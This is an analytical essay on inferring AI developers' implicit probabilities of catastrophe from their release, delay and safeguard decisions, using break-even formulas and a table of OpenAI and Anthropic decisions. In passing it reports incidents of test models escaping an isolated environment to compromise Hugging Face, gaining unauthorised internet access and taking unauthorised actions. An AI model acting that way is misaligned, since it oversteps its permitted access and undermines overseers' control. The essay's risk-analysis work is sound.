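# Inferring AI developers' implicit probabilities of catastrophe from their release decisions

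## What it means to infer a probability from a choice

Inverse decision analysis is a way of inferring a decision-maker's probabilities or values from past choices. Economists have applied it to households buying insurance, and medical statisticians to rules for cancer screening. Analysts can also apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models, which many researchers think could contribute to a catastrophe. These companies repeatedly decide whether to release, restrict or delay a new model, or pause work on it. Releasing a model soon brings the company money and influence, but a catastrophe would cause an enormous loss. If an analyst can estimate the size of both the gains and the loss, they can calculate the highest probability the company could have assigned to a catastrophe and still have released the model rationally.

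Inferring a probability from an observed choice means finding the probability, or range of probabilities, that would make the choice sensible under explicit assumptions. This implied probability may differ from the stated probability, which is the one a person or organisation says they hold.

### Running a decision backwards

In ordinary decision analysis, the analyst works forwards from probabilities to a choice. The analyst lists the options, gives each possible event a probability and each outcome a value, and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. Suppose an insurer offers a cyclist a year's theft cover on a $1,000 bicycle for $20. If she thinks the chance of theft is 5%, going without cover costs her $50 on average, so she should buy it. At 1%, it costs her $10 on average, so she should not. The two options are equally good at 2%, which is the $20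 premium divided by the bicycle's $1,000 value.

Suppose nobody knows how likely she thought theft was, but the insurer's records show that she declined the policy. Declining makes sense only if the chance of theft multiplied by $1,000 is no more than $20, so she acted as if the chance was at most 2%. Her actual estimate may have been 1.9%, or zero. If she had bought the policy, the same reasoning would imply a chance of at least 2%. Finding both limits requires another choice. If she had accepted similar cover at $10 the year before, and her estimate had not changed since, her implied probability would lie between 1% and 2%.

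The calculation assumes she is risk-neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payoff. Many insurance customers do not behave that way. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most buyers of home insurance chose low deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays), even though the extra cover cost well over its expected value. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose for their cars and homes. They estimated each household's real chance of making a claim and compared it with the chance that would explain its choices. Households facing a 2% chance chose roughly as if it were 8%, and those facing 10% as if it were 16%. The data are consistent with households overestimating the danger, but also with their knowing the odds and giving a small chance of loss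 extra weight anyway.

The 2% ceiling holds even if the cyclist who declined cover dislikes risk. That dislike would make cover more attractive to her than the averages suggest, so if she still turned it down, she must have put the chance of theft below 2%. The 2% floor for a cyclist who bought cover is less secure, because a buyer who dislikes risk may pay $20 even if she thinks the chance of theft is below 2%.

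*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) distinguishes a forward problem from an inverse problem. The forward problem is to work out how an ideal chooser with given aims would act. The inverse problem is to describe how somebody does act relative to that standard, and the framework allows for choosers with biased beliefs. An implied probability is also relative to a standard, because it is the belief an ideal chooser would have needed to make the same choice. How close it is to the real chooser's belief depends on how closely that chooser met the standard.

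### Where the method comes from

The idea that bets measure belief goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1920s essay "Truth and Probability". In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped treating these probabilities as psychological. He treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes to the person choosing. On that reading, the cyclist's 2% is a number that makes her choices consistent, and it need not match any feeling of confidence.

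The statistician Leonard Savage based a theory of probability on choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of his 1954 book, Savage (1972) contrasts asking a person which of two events is more probable with what he calls behavioural interrogation. In his example, a man holds a brown egg and a white one, both unbroken. An experimenter offers him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with fresh ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. Only his belief can explain the choice, because the prize is the same for either egg and the promise of fresh eggs removes any other interest he might have in how the eggs turn out.

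Real decisions are seldom clear-cut, and even a consistent set of choices may not reveal what a person believes. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules can be represented as having definite probabilities and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record the objection that a person could satisfy the rules and still have actual beliefs quite unlike the derived ones. It is therefore safer to say "she acted as if the chance was at most 2%" than "she believed the chance was at most 2%". The second claim also needs evidence about how she made up her mind.

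The first work under the name inverse decision theory came from medicine, and it inferred losses rather than probabilities. Medical researchers can often estimate how likely a disease is and how accurate a test is, but they struggle to say how bad it is to treat a healthy patient or miss a sick one when both money and suffering count. Where doctors already follow an accepted rule, *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) takes the probabilities as given and finds the set of losses for which that rule would be the best one.

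Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) made an earlier inference of this kind in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*. They modelled the standard procedure for finding precancerous changes in the cervix, in which a positive Pap smear leads to a colposcopy (a closer visual examination), a positive colposcopy to a biopsy, and a positive biopsy to treatment. They took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and from a sample of 624 women, assumed that the procedure was optimal, and worked out what costs and losses would make it so. They found that doctors would do better to skip the biopsy and treat on a positive colposcopy whenever the net loss from treating a healthy woman was less than 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy. Anyone who defends the biopsy as the best policy must therefore think that this loss is at least 1.4 times that cost. This is a limit on a value, just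 as the refused premium gave a limit on a probability.

The inference depends on the assumption that the procedure is optimal. The 2006 paper reported evidence in favour of the standard procedure, but a year later, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, largely the same team (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) concluded that it was probably not optimal, and that a rule requiring a biopsy after every positive smear would do better. They therefore distinguish two uses of the method. If a rule is optimal, the losses derived from it are information about what matters to the people who follow it. If it is not, the losses show only what somebody would have to value for the rule to make sense, and the researcher can ask whether any reasonable person has those values. The second, more modest use carries over to AI developers. An analyst can report that a release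 would be sensible only if the developer put the risk below some figure, without claiming that the developer ever thought in those terms.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the general form. For a yes-or-no decision with two kinds of mistake, the best rule is to act whenever the probability that action is needed reaches a threshold, c. The threshold is the extra loss from acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that loss and the extra loss from failing to act when action was needed. For the cyclist, needless cover costs $20 more than no cover. If a thief comes, going without cover costs $980 more than having it, since she loses $1,000 but saves the $20 premium. So c = 20 / (20 + 980) = 0.02, the 2% from before.

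Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the probabilities, and recover c from the point at which decisions switch. To infer beliefs, the analyst instead calculates c from assumed gains and losses, and infers from the choice whether the chooser's probability was above or below c. Laidlaw and Russell also show that decisions made under certainty reveal nothing about c. For example, any government would release a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, so an observer can't learn from the release how that government weighs freedom against disease. Similarly, an analyst learns almost nothing about a chooser's beliefs from a choice that almost any belief would have produced. If the bicycle were worth $21, declining cover that costs $20 would show only that the cyclist put the probability of theft below about 95%.

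### Why try it on AI developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An insurer can estimate the probability of theft by counting past thefts, but there are no past catastrophes caused by advanced AI to count. The alternative is to ask the people who know the technology best, but they may not answer candidly. They might understate the probability to avoid regulation or lawsuits, or overstate it to advertise how powerful their product is, so an outsider cannot be sure whether to adjust their answer up or down.

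Stated probabilities of catastrophe can be badly wrong even when there is a record to check them against. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, compares estimates of the chance that a shuttle flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Management put it at 1 in 100,000, which implies that a shuttle could be launched every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. Both groups could consult the record of earlier rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. Feynman concluded that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for outsiders or for itself. Estimates of AI risk have no comparable record to be checked against.

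Direct questions distort even candid answers. In *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023) note that experts drift towards any number in the question, give too much weight to whatever they saw last, and keep unpopular views to themselves in groups. Hypothetical bets avoid some of this, but the expert loses nothing by answering wrongly. They propose inferring an expert's probability for a rare and serious event from decisions already made on the job, such as a parole board's rulings. This is the closest existing method to what an analyst would attempt with AI developers, though developers make only a handful of dissimilar decisions, compared with a parole board's thousands of similar ones.

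Release means making a model available to people outside the company, whether through a consumer product, through a service that other firms' software can call, or by publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) for anyone to download. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the model is also released. A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it in its own research and on its own computers, so withholding a model does not always avoid the risk.

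A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It resembles a person's answer when asked what they would do in a given situation. Savage placed this kind of asking halfway between questioning people and watching them, and thought it a compromise between economy and rigour for learning how people really behave. A framework is a promise about future conduct, and keeping it requires little of the developer until a test finds a dangerous capability.

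Catastrophe is the hardest term to define. Writers on AI risk use it for anything from an attack that kills thousands to human extinction. If the gain from release is held fixed, a loss a thousand times larger makes the ceiling on the implied probability roughly a thousand times lower. A usable definition states a size of harm, a period, and a causal link to the model, such as at least a million deaths within ten years that would not have happened without the model. The analyst must choose one definition before computing anything and keep to it, because one person can consistently give a 10% chance to a costly AI-assisted cyberattack and a 0.1% chance to extinction. Comparing an implied probability of one event with a stated probability of the other would suggest a contradiction where there is none.

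### Five assumptions

Inferring a probability from a choice depends on five assumptions. They hold well enough in the cyclist's case, but any of them may fail in a developer's.

1. *The analyst knows the options.* The cyclist could buy or decline. A developer can also release to selected customers, add safeguards, or wait a month, and the inference depends on which of these it passed over. If the realistic alternative to releasing today was releasing in a month, the gain at stake is about a month's advantage and not the whole worth of the product. Savage describes a hot man who would like a swim most, then a shower, then a beer. Once he picks the swim, an observer has no way of telling how he ranked the other two.

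2. *The decision-maker was free to choose.* If a lender had required the cyclist to insure, her purchase would show nothing about her view of thieves. Laws, government orders and contracts can settle a release date in the same way, as can a plain shortage of computing power to serve customers.

3. *The analyst knows the gains and losses as the decision-maker saw them.* Suppose the cyclist's parents would have paid $800 towards a new bicycle. Her own loss is then $200, and by declining she shows only that she put the chance of theft at no more than 10%. For a developer the analyst has to supply figures for revenue, for influence over the technology, and for how heavily the company counts harm to strangers. The choice itself cannot supply them, since, as Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, point out, more than one pairing of beliefs and values always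 fits the same behaviour.

4. *One stable decision-maker chose.* The range of 1% to 2% came from putting together two of the cyclist's choices, and it would mean nothing if her husband had made the earlier one. Companies have boards, chief executives and research staff who may disagree as widely as the shuttle's engineers and managers did, and who leave and are replaced.

5. *The choice responded to the belief.* The cyclist may have thrown the insurer's letter away unread. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025), a paper that builds on the work of Falconer and colleagues, makes this a condition for selecting decisions to study at all: the decision has to reflect the expert's uncertainty about the event. Shuttle launches met the condition poorly. Feynman found that reviewers often accepted a risk because earlier flights had carried it without failing, and a launch approved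 on those grounds would have gone ahead under a wide range of beliefs about the danger. For a developer, the useful evidence is whether a worse test result has ever changed what the company did.

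## Bounding a probability from a single decision

The cyclist's 2% is the premium divided by the value of the bicycle. A developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to release a finished model today or in three months.

### The break-even rule

B is the gain from releasing now, and L is the loss the company would count if a catastrophe happened. The added risk is how much releasing now, rather than waiting, raises the probability of catastrophe. The rule then takes four steps.

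1. Leaving catastrophe aside, the company is better off by B if it releases now.
2. Releasing now also costs it, on average, the added risk multiplied by L.
3. A risk-neutral company therefore releases only if B is at least the added risk multiplied by L.
4. Dividing both sides by L, the added risk is at most B/L.

If the company waits instead, the added risk is at least B/L. At exactly B/L, the break-even probability, the two options are equally good.

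In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer releases a model now instead of waiting three months, and the head start is worth $2 billion to it. A catastrophe would destroy the company, which is worth $500 billion, and the company counts no other loss, though society would lose far more. The break-even probability is 2/500, or 0.4%, so the company acted as if releasing early added at most that much risk of catastrophe.

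As with the cyclist, the 0.4% is a limit, not an estimate. The release is equally consistent with a belief of 0.3% and a belief of one in a billion. If the company had waited, 0.4% would have been a lower limit, and the decision would have been equally consistent with beliefs of 0.5% and 50%.

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) conclude from terrorism insurance premiums that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on a $303 million American property below 1 in 30,000. The median premium for such a property in 2009 was $9,541 a year, and an insurer charging that price should expect to pay out less than it collects. The bound assumes that an attack would cost the insurer the full $303 million. But the federal government was reinsuring part of the industry's terrorism risk, and if it had borne half the loss on this property, the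 same premium would imply only that the chance was below about 1 in 16,000.

Some versions of the rule put B + L in the denominator. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people), says that deployment pays when

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0.

Here π is the chance that deployment does not end in ruin, V is the value of the technology, 1 − S is the share of that value the first company keeps, D is the damage from ruin, and I is the cost of deploying. Rearranged, the condition requires the chance of ruin to be below the net gain, (1 − S)V − I, divided by (1 − S)V + D. The denominator includes the gain because a ruined company never collects it. Including it lowers the ceiling in the running example from 0.4% to 0.398%, which is too little to matter. The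 model is mainly about how a rival can push a company into deploying even when the condition fails.

Mistakes in B and L matter much more. The table shows the break-even probability when either figure is ten times smaller or larger than in the example.

| | L = $50 billion | L = $500 billion | L = $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = $200 million | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| B = $2 billion | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
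| B = $20 billion | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |

(In the bottom left corner the simple rule is no longer accurate. Counting the lost gain, the ceiling there is 29%.)

An outsider could easily misjudge either figure by a factor of three in either direction, so the break-even probability could lie anywhere from about 0.04% to 3.6%. The safe ceiling for a release is the top of that range, which combines the largest plausible gain with the smallest plausible loss, and the safe floor for a decision to wait is the bottom. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating rare AI harms in bands as coarse as an order of magnitude, because there is too little history to support precise probabilities. Implied probabilities should be reported just as coarsely, and with inputs this rough, "below a few per cent" is a fair summary of the example.

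### What waiting would have cost, and what it would have bought

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. However important the journey, the gain is only five minutes, because the passengers can still arrive if they wait. Häggström likens this to OpenAI's decision whether to release GPT-5, and compares the five minutes with all the good that GPT-5 might do. If OpenAI could have released the same model later, the five minutes correspond more closely to the benefit of having it sooner.

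In the running example, suppose the model will earn $20 billion over its lifetime, or $18 billion if the company waits three months to release it. The gain from not waiting, B, is then $2 billion. Using $20 billion for B would give a ceiling of 4%, which is ten times too high. That figure would be correct only if the alternative was never to release the model.

The added risk of releasing now also depends on what would happen during a delay. Waiting three months reduces the risk mainly if somebody uses the time, for instance if testers find a dangerous capability and engineers fix it, or if software makers repair flaws that the model could exploit. If the company thinks this work would remove half of the total risk from releasing the model, the 0.4% ceiling on added risk implies a ceiling of 0.8% on the total. If it thinks the work would remove only a tenth, the ceiling on the total rises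 to 4%. A company that has no faith in its tests can therefore release a model it considers quite dangerous, and an analyst who reads 0.4% as its view of the total risk will overstate its confidence that the model is safe.

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home, or run a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, and testing is best for patients whose probability falls between them. The same approach works for a developer. Suppose the three-month test catches half of all catastrophically dangerous models and never fails a safe one, and the company shelves any model that fails.

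- Testing costs $2 billion in delay and removes half the risk, so releasing at once is better only if the total risk is below 2/(500 × 0.5), or 0.8%.
- A model that passes is worth $18 billion, but half of the original risk remains. Shelving it without a test is better only if the total risk is above about 18/(500 × 0.5), or roughly 7%.

A company that delays to run the test, and would act on the result, therefore reveals that its implicit probability of catastrophe is between about 0.8% and 7%. An immediate release or an outright cancellation would reveal only one bound. The range depends on the quality of the test. If the test also failed 5% of safe models, the lower bound would rise to about 1.2%, because the company would lose some good products. If the company would release the model whatever the result, the test removes no risk, and the delay needs some other explanation.

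A release can also have a positive expected value and still be a mistake, if testing first is worth more. At a total risk of 3%, releasing the example model immediately is worth $5 billion on average: $20 billion in earnings minus an expected loss of $15 billion. Testing first is worth about $10 billion. In the economics of real options, meaning the freedom to invest later rather than now, the general rule is that a firm facing an irreversible investment and uncertain payoffs should usually demand more than a positive net value before committing (*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, 2026). The paper models businesses that can deploy AI now, wait, or pay for a limited pilot that teaches them something before they commit. Releasing a model to a few selected customers is similar to running such a pilot.

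The inference also depends on how far a release can be undone. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. For the same potential gain and loss, publishing the weights implies more confidence that the model is safe, because the company gives up the chance to limit the harm later. Jones (2023) makes a related point about society in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in exchange for faster economic growth. Jones adds that it may be best to delay until the risk can be lowered, and that the calculation applies once no further reduction is possible.

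### Companies that dislike risk

The example so far assumes that the company is risk-neutral. If it is risk-averse, the 0.4% ceiling still holds, as the cyclist's did, but the highest probability consistent with its decision may be far lower.

Decision analysts measure a company's attitude with a figure called its risk tolerance, which is roughly the largest sum it would accept an even chance of winning if the alternative was losing half that sum. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, reports that the decision analyst Ronald Howard, after interviewing top executives, typically found a risk tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of the company's equity (the shareholders' stake as the accounts record it). Suppose that the example company's book value is the full $500 billion, which is generous. Its risk tolerance, R, is then about $83 billion.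 If waiting would avoid the catastrophe entirely, the usual formula for a company of this kind gives a break-even probability of

(e^(B/R) − 1) / (e^(L/R) − 1) = (e^0.024 − 1) / (e^6 − 1) ≈ 0.006%.

Howard's rule puts the threshold at about 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000, which is more than sixty times lower than the risk-neutral figure of 0.4%. The rule is a weak guide to AI developers because it came from a few oil and chemical companies, whose executives were not thinking about losing the whole firm. But a company this cautious might wait over a risk of 0.006%, so its decision to wait would not imply a risk of at least 0.4%. A risk-seeking company might release at 1%, so its decision to release would not imply a risk below 0.4%, though waiting would still imply at least that much.

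Jones finds a similar effect for society. In one version of the model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, measured by the parameter γ. The cutoff is 35% with γ close to 1, 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the cutoff only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much satisfaction consumption can bring. If AI also halved the death rate, the cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because longer lives do not lose value the way extra consumption does. A developer whose leaders expect AI to cure diseases and count those cures as part of their gain could therefore accept a much larger risk than its revenue would suggest.

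Patience has a less predictable effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates similar cutoffs for immediate extinction, and finds that more patient people would accept a higher risk because they care more about the rapid growth that follows if all goes well. But in Jones's case of infinite consumption with γ = 2 and no change in death rates, giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. Patient people put more value on both the future growth they could gain and the future they could lose, so an analyst can't assume that a far-sighted developer must have put the risk lower than a short-sighted one.

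### Paying to reduce the risk

A company's decision to pay for a safeguard implies a lower bound on the probability it assigns to catastrophe. Suppose the company pays C for a safeguard that it expects to remove a share s of the risk. The safeguard's expected value is the prior risk × s × L, where the prior risk is the probability of catastrophe without the safeguard. Paying for it makes sense only if that value is at least C, so the prior risk must be at least C/(s × L). If the example company pays $1 billion to remove half the risk, it acts as if the prior risk is at least $1 billion/(0.5 × $500 billion), or 0.4%.

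The lower bound is higher when the company expects the precaution to be less effective. If it expected the same $1 billion to remove only a tenth of the risk, it must have put the risk without the precaution at 2% or more to think the money well spent. The analyst therefore needs to know how effective the company expected the precaution to be, which may differ from how effective it was.

Mueller and Stewart applied this formula to the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on domestic security by 2009, compared with 2001. They assumed that the money removed 45% of the risk of a successful attack. For attacks causing $100 million of damage each, the spending would break even only if 1,667 a year would otherwise have succeeded. For a nuclear explosion in Manhattan costing $5 trillion, the break-even rate would be one every thirty years. Mueller and Stewart concluded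 that the spending was excessive, not that officials expected four attacks a day. They used the calculation to judge a policy, as Davies and colleagues suggested for medical rules.

They also explain why officials might overspend without expecting many attacks. A politician who supports more security measures is never proved wrong, while one who opposes them takes the blame for any later attack. A developer's safeguard might also have side benefits, such as reassuring customers, helping with recruitment, or keeping regulators away. If these were worth $600 million to the example company, only $400 million of the $1 billion would count as spending to reduce the risk, and the floor would fall from 0.4% to 0.16%.

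The Covid-19 pandemic allows a rough check, because the size of the danger is known. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doubts that 4% was the best amount to spend. With GDP of about $85,000 per person, the loss was about $3,400 each. American agencies value a life at around $10 million. If the lost activity removed half of the risk, the spending implies a risk of at least 3,400/(0.5 × 10,000,000), or about 0.07%. This lower bound holds, but it is less than a quarter of the true risk, so treating it as an estimate would badly understate the danger.

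A company's decision to stop spending on risk reduction also puts an upper bound on its implicit probability. Suppose the example company could have paid a second $1 billion to remove a further fifth of the original risk, and declined. This implies a prior risk of at most 1/(0.2 × 500), or 1%, so the two decisions together place the prior risk between 0.4% and 1%. If the company then released the model, and waiting would have avoided the remaining risk entirely, the half that remained after the first $1 billion was at most 0.4%, and the prior risk was at most 0.8%.

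### Forty releases

A small upper bound on the risk of each release can still allow a large total risk. Suppose the example company, or several companies like it, makes 40 releases, each with an added risk of 0.4%. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the releases causes a catastrophe is 0.996⁴⁰, or about 85%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 15%.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because at 2% per release humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, to be exact). Aaronson's 2% was a limit for AI development as a whole. Someone who sets a total limit of 2% and expects 40 equally risky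 releases can accept only about 0.05% for each.

The 15% assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. The danger may depend on a single fact about the technology, such as whether models trained in a certain way turn against their users. If that fact would cause a catastrophe at the first release or not at all, the total risk from 40 releases stays near 0.4%. If instead each release brings a separate danger and no two could happen together, the total is the sum, 16%. A company that accepted a 0.4% risk for its first release may also put the risk of its thirtieth much lower after 29 harmless ones, or much higher if its models have become far more capable.

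## Building the record of release decisions

To apply the break-even rule to a real developer, an analyst needs a list of its decisions, with enough detail about each to estimate B, L and what waiting would have changed. Much of this information is public, in developers' safety frameworks, blog posts and system cards (reports on how a new model was tested and what the tests found). But developers write these for customers, regulators and researchers, so the analyst has to extract the inputs and fill some gaps.

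### Coding a decision

Each entry needs the date, the options open at the time, the option chosen, what the developer knew, the reason it gave, what it gave up, and whether it was free to choose.

A developer can make several decisions about one model on different dates. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Each step should have its own entry because the dangers differ. Criminals cannot misuse a model that only employees can reach, but such a model can still do damage inside the company if it disobeys its instructions.

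Companies seldom list the options they rejected. OpenAI came close in its GPT-4 system card (2023), where it reported asking expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race among AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. Because OpenAI knew of this option and launched anyway, the analyst can record a six-month delay as a rejected alternative. Where no such document exists, the analyst can safely assume that the company could have tested for a few more weeks, since almost any company could.

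The entry should include only what the developer knew at the time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. An analyst coding a decision from mid-August should use the earlier, weaker finding.

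The record should copy the stated reason as closely as possible, because a company may have several and weight them differently in different places. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a pause and cited both this incident and Astra's possible cyber capabilities. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The reason matters because a company reacting to a breach may mainly want to avoid another embarrassing one.

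Developers almost never put a price on what they gave up. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no figures. The analyst should therefore record quantities such as days of delay, computing power used or customers turned away, and convert them into money as a separate step, so that anyone who disagrees with the conversion can redo it.

Freedom to choose has four grades: free, bound by the company's own policy, under government pressure, and forced. Decisions under a company's own policy are the hardest to interpret, because they partly reflect what the company believed when it wrote the policy and partly the embarrassment it would suffer by breaking it. OpenAI, for example, promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to have safeguards in place even during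 development if a model reaches "Critical". But OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, and they can rewrite the framework itself. They were preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The record should exclude restrictions that a developer imposed for reasons unrelated to safety, because they are not evidence of how it viewed the risk of catastrophe. For example, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026, in the same weeks that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a safety pause. Siddiqui (2026) explains in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep enough for existing subscribers.

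### Twelve decisions

The table applies the scheme to decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic. "Own policy" means that the company's safety framework called for at least part of what the company did.

| Date | Choice | Alternative passed over | What the developer knew, and its reason | What it gave up | Free to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, the full model last | Publish the full model at once | The model wrote fluent text; OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation and spam | Nine months of openness, but no product sales | Yes |
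| Aug 2022–Mar 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 about seven months after training it | Release sooner, or wait six months more | Early versions gave harmful answers; OpenAI wanted time for safety work | Months of sales | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards | Keep the old safeguards, or test for longer | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons such as biological ones | Computing power for filters, some legitimate uses | Own policy |
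| July 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent and treats it as High in biology | Release without the extra safeguards | No definitive evidence of danger; OpenAI called the step precautionary | Cost of filters and monitoring | Own policy |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview to its staff | Review it for longer first | Early signs of very strong capabilities; a 24-hour review had gone well | One day | Yes |
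| 7 Apr 2026 | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to partners | General release | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | General sales | Yes |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models | None within the law | Order from the US Commerce Department | Sales until 1 July | Forced |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at first | Full release | Request from the US government | Early sales | Under pressure |
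| Aug 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and postpones its largest run | Carry on training | Hugging Face incident; possible Critical cyber capability | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Partly own policy |
| Early Sept 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards | Wait longer | OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Cost of the safeguards | Own policy |
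| 20 Sept–1 Oct 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Fix the fault while training continued | A research model had gained limited internet access | Eleven days | Yes |
| 28 Sept 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Release in October as planned | The model took unauthorised actions in tests | Some weeks of sales of an upgrade | Yes |

The GPT-2 decision is very weak evidence of how likely OpenAI thought catastrophe was. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was holding back the full model because of potential misuse, and most of the misuse it described was deception and spam. OpenAI also had no product built on GPT-2 to sell, so B and the implied floor were both close to zero.

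OpenAI gave up more by delaying GPT-4, but it used the delay to improve the product as well as to make it safer. The training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests also made it better at following ordinary ones. If product improvements alone would have justified half of the delay, only the other half counts as a sacrifice for safety.

The two 2025 releases each combine a safeguard with a launch, so each implies both a floor and a ceiling on the developer's probability of catastrophe. The example company's release did the same, since it bought a $1 billion safeguard and then released its model. Neither 2025 developer had established that its model was dangerous. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for previous models, and OpenAI reasoned similarly in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card*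 (2025). "High" in OpenAI's framework refers to a level of capability and doesn't imply a high probability of disaster.

A policy that covers many models should count as one decision. In December 2025 OpenAI said it would plan as though new models could pose a high cybersecurity risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). If ten later models received cyber safeguards because of that policy, counting them as ten judgements would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

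### The hard case: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence about catastrophe than it seems. It looks like strong evidence of fear because the company had its most capable model ready and chose not to sell it widely, though no rule or government is known to have stopped it from doing so.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the decision to limit access largely to the model's cyber skills. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. Such skills can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

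In a footnote, Anthropic said that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The footnote is weak evidence that Anthropic saw no catastrophic danger in a general release, although elsewhere in the card the company did judge catastrophic risks to be low. Anthropic assessed four threats under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks by outsiders were not among them, so even a company that feared a catastrophic cyberattack could have written the same footnote. The footnote does establish that the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model, which makes the decision more informative about the losses the company expected.

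Those losses need not have been catastrophic. Suppose the example company faces the same choice, but releasing the model generally now is worth $2 billion more to it than doing so in three months. Partners will pay $500 million in the meantime, so the restriction costs it $1.5 billion. If catastrophe were its only worry, and the restriction removed all of the added risk, the floor would be 1.5/500, or 0.3%. But suppose it also fears a wave of ordinary cyberattacks that would cost it $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers.

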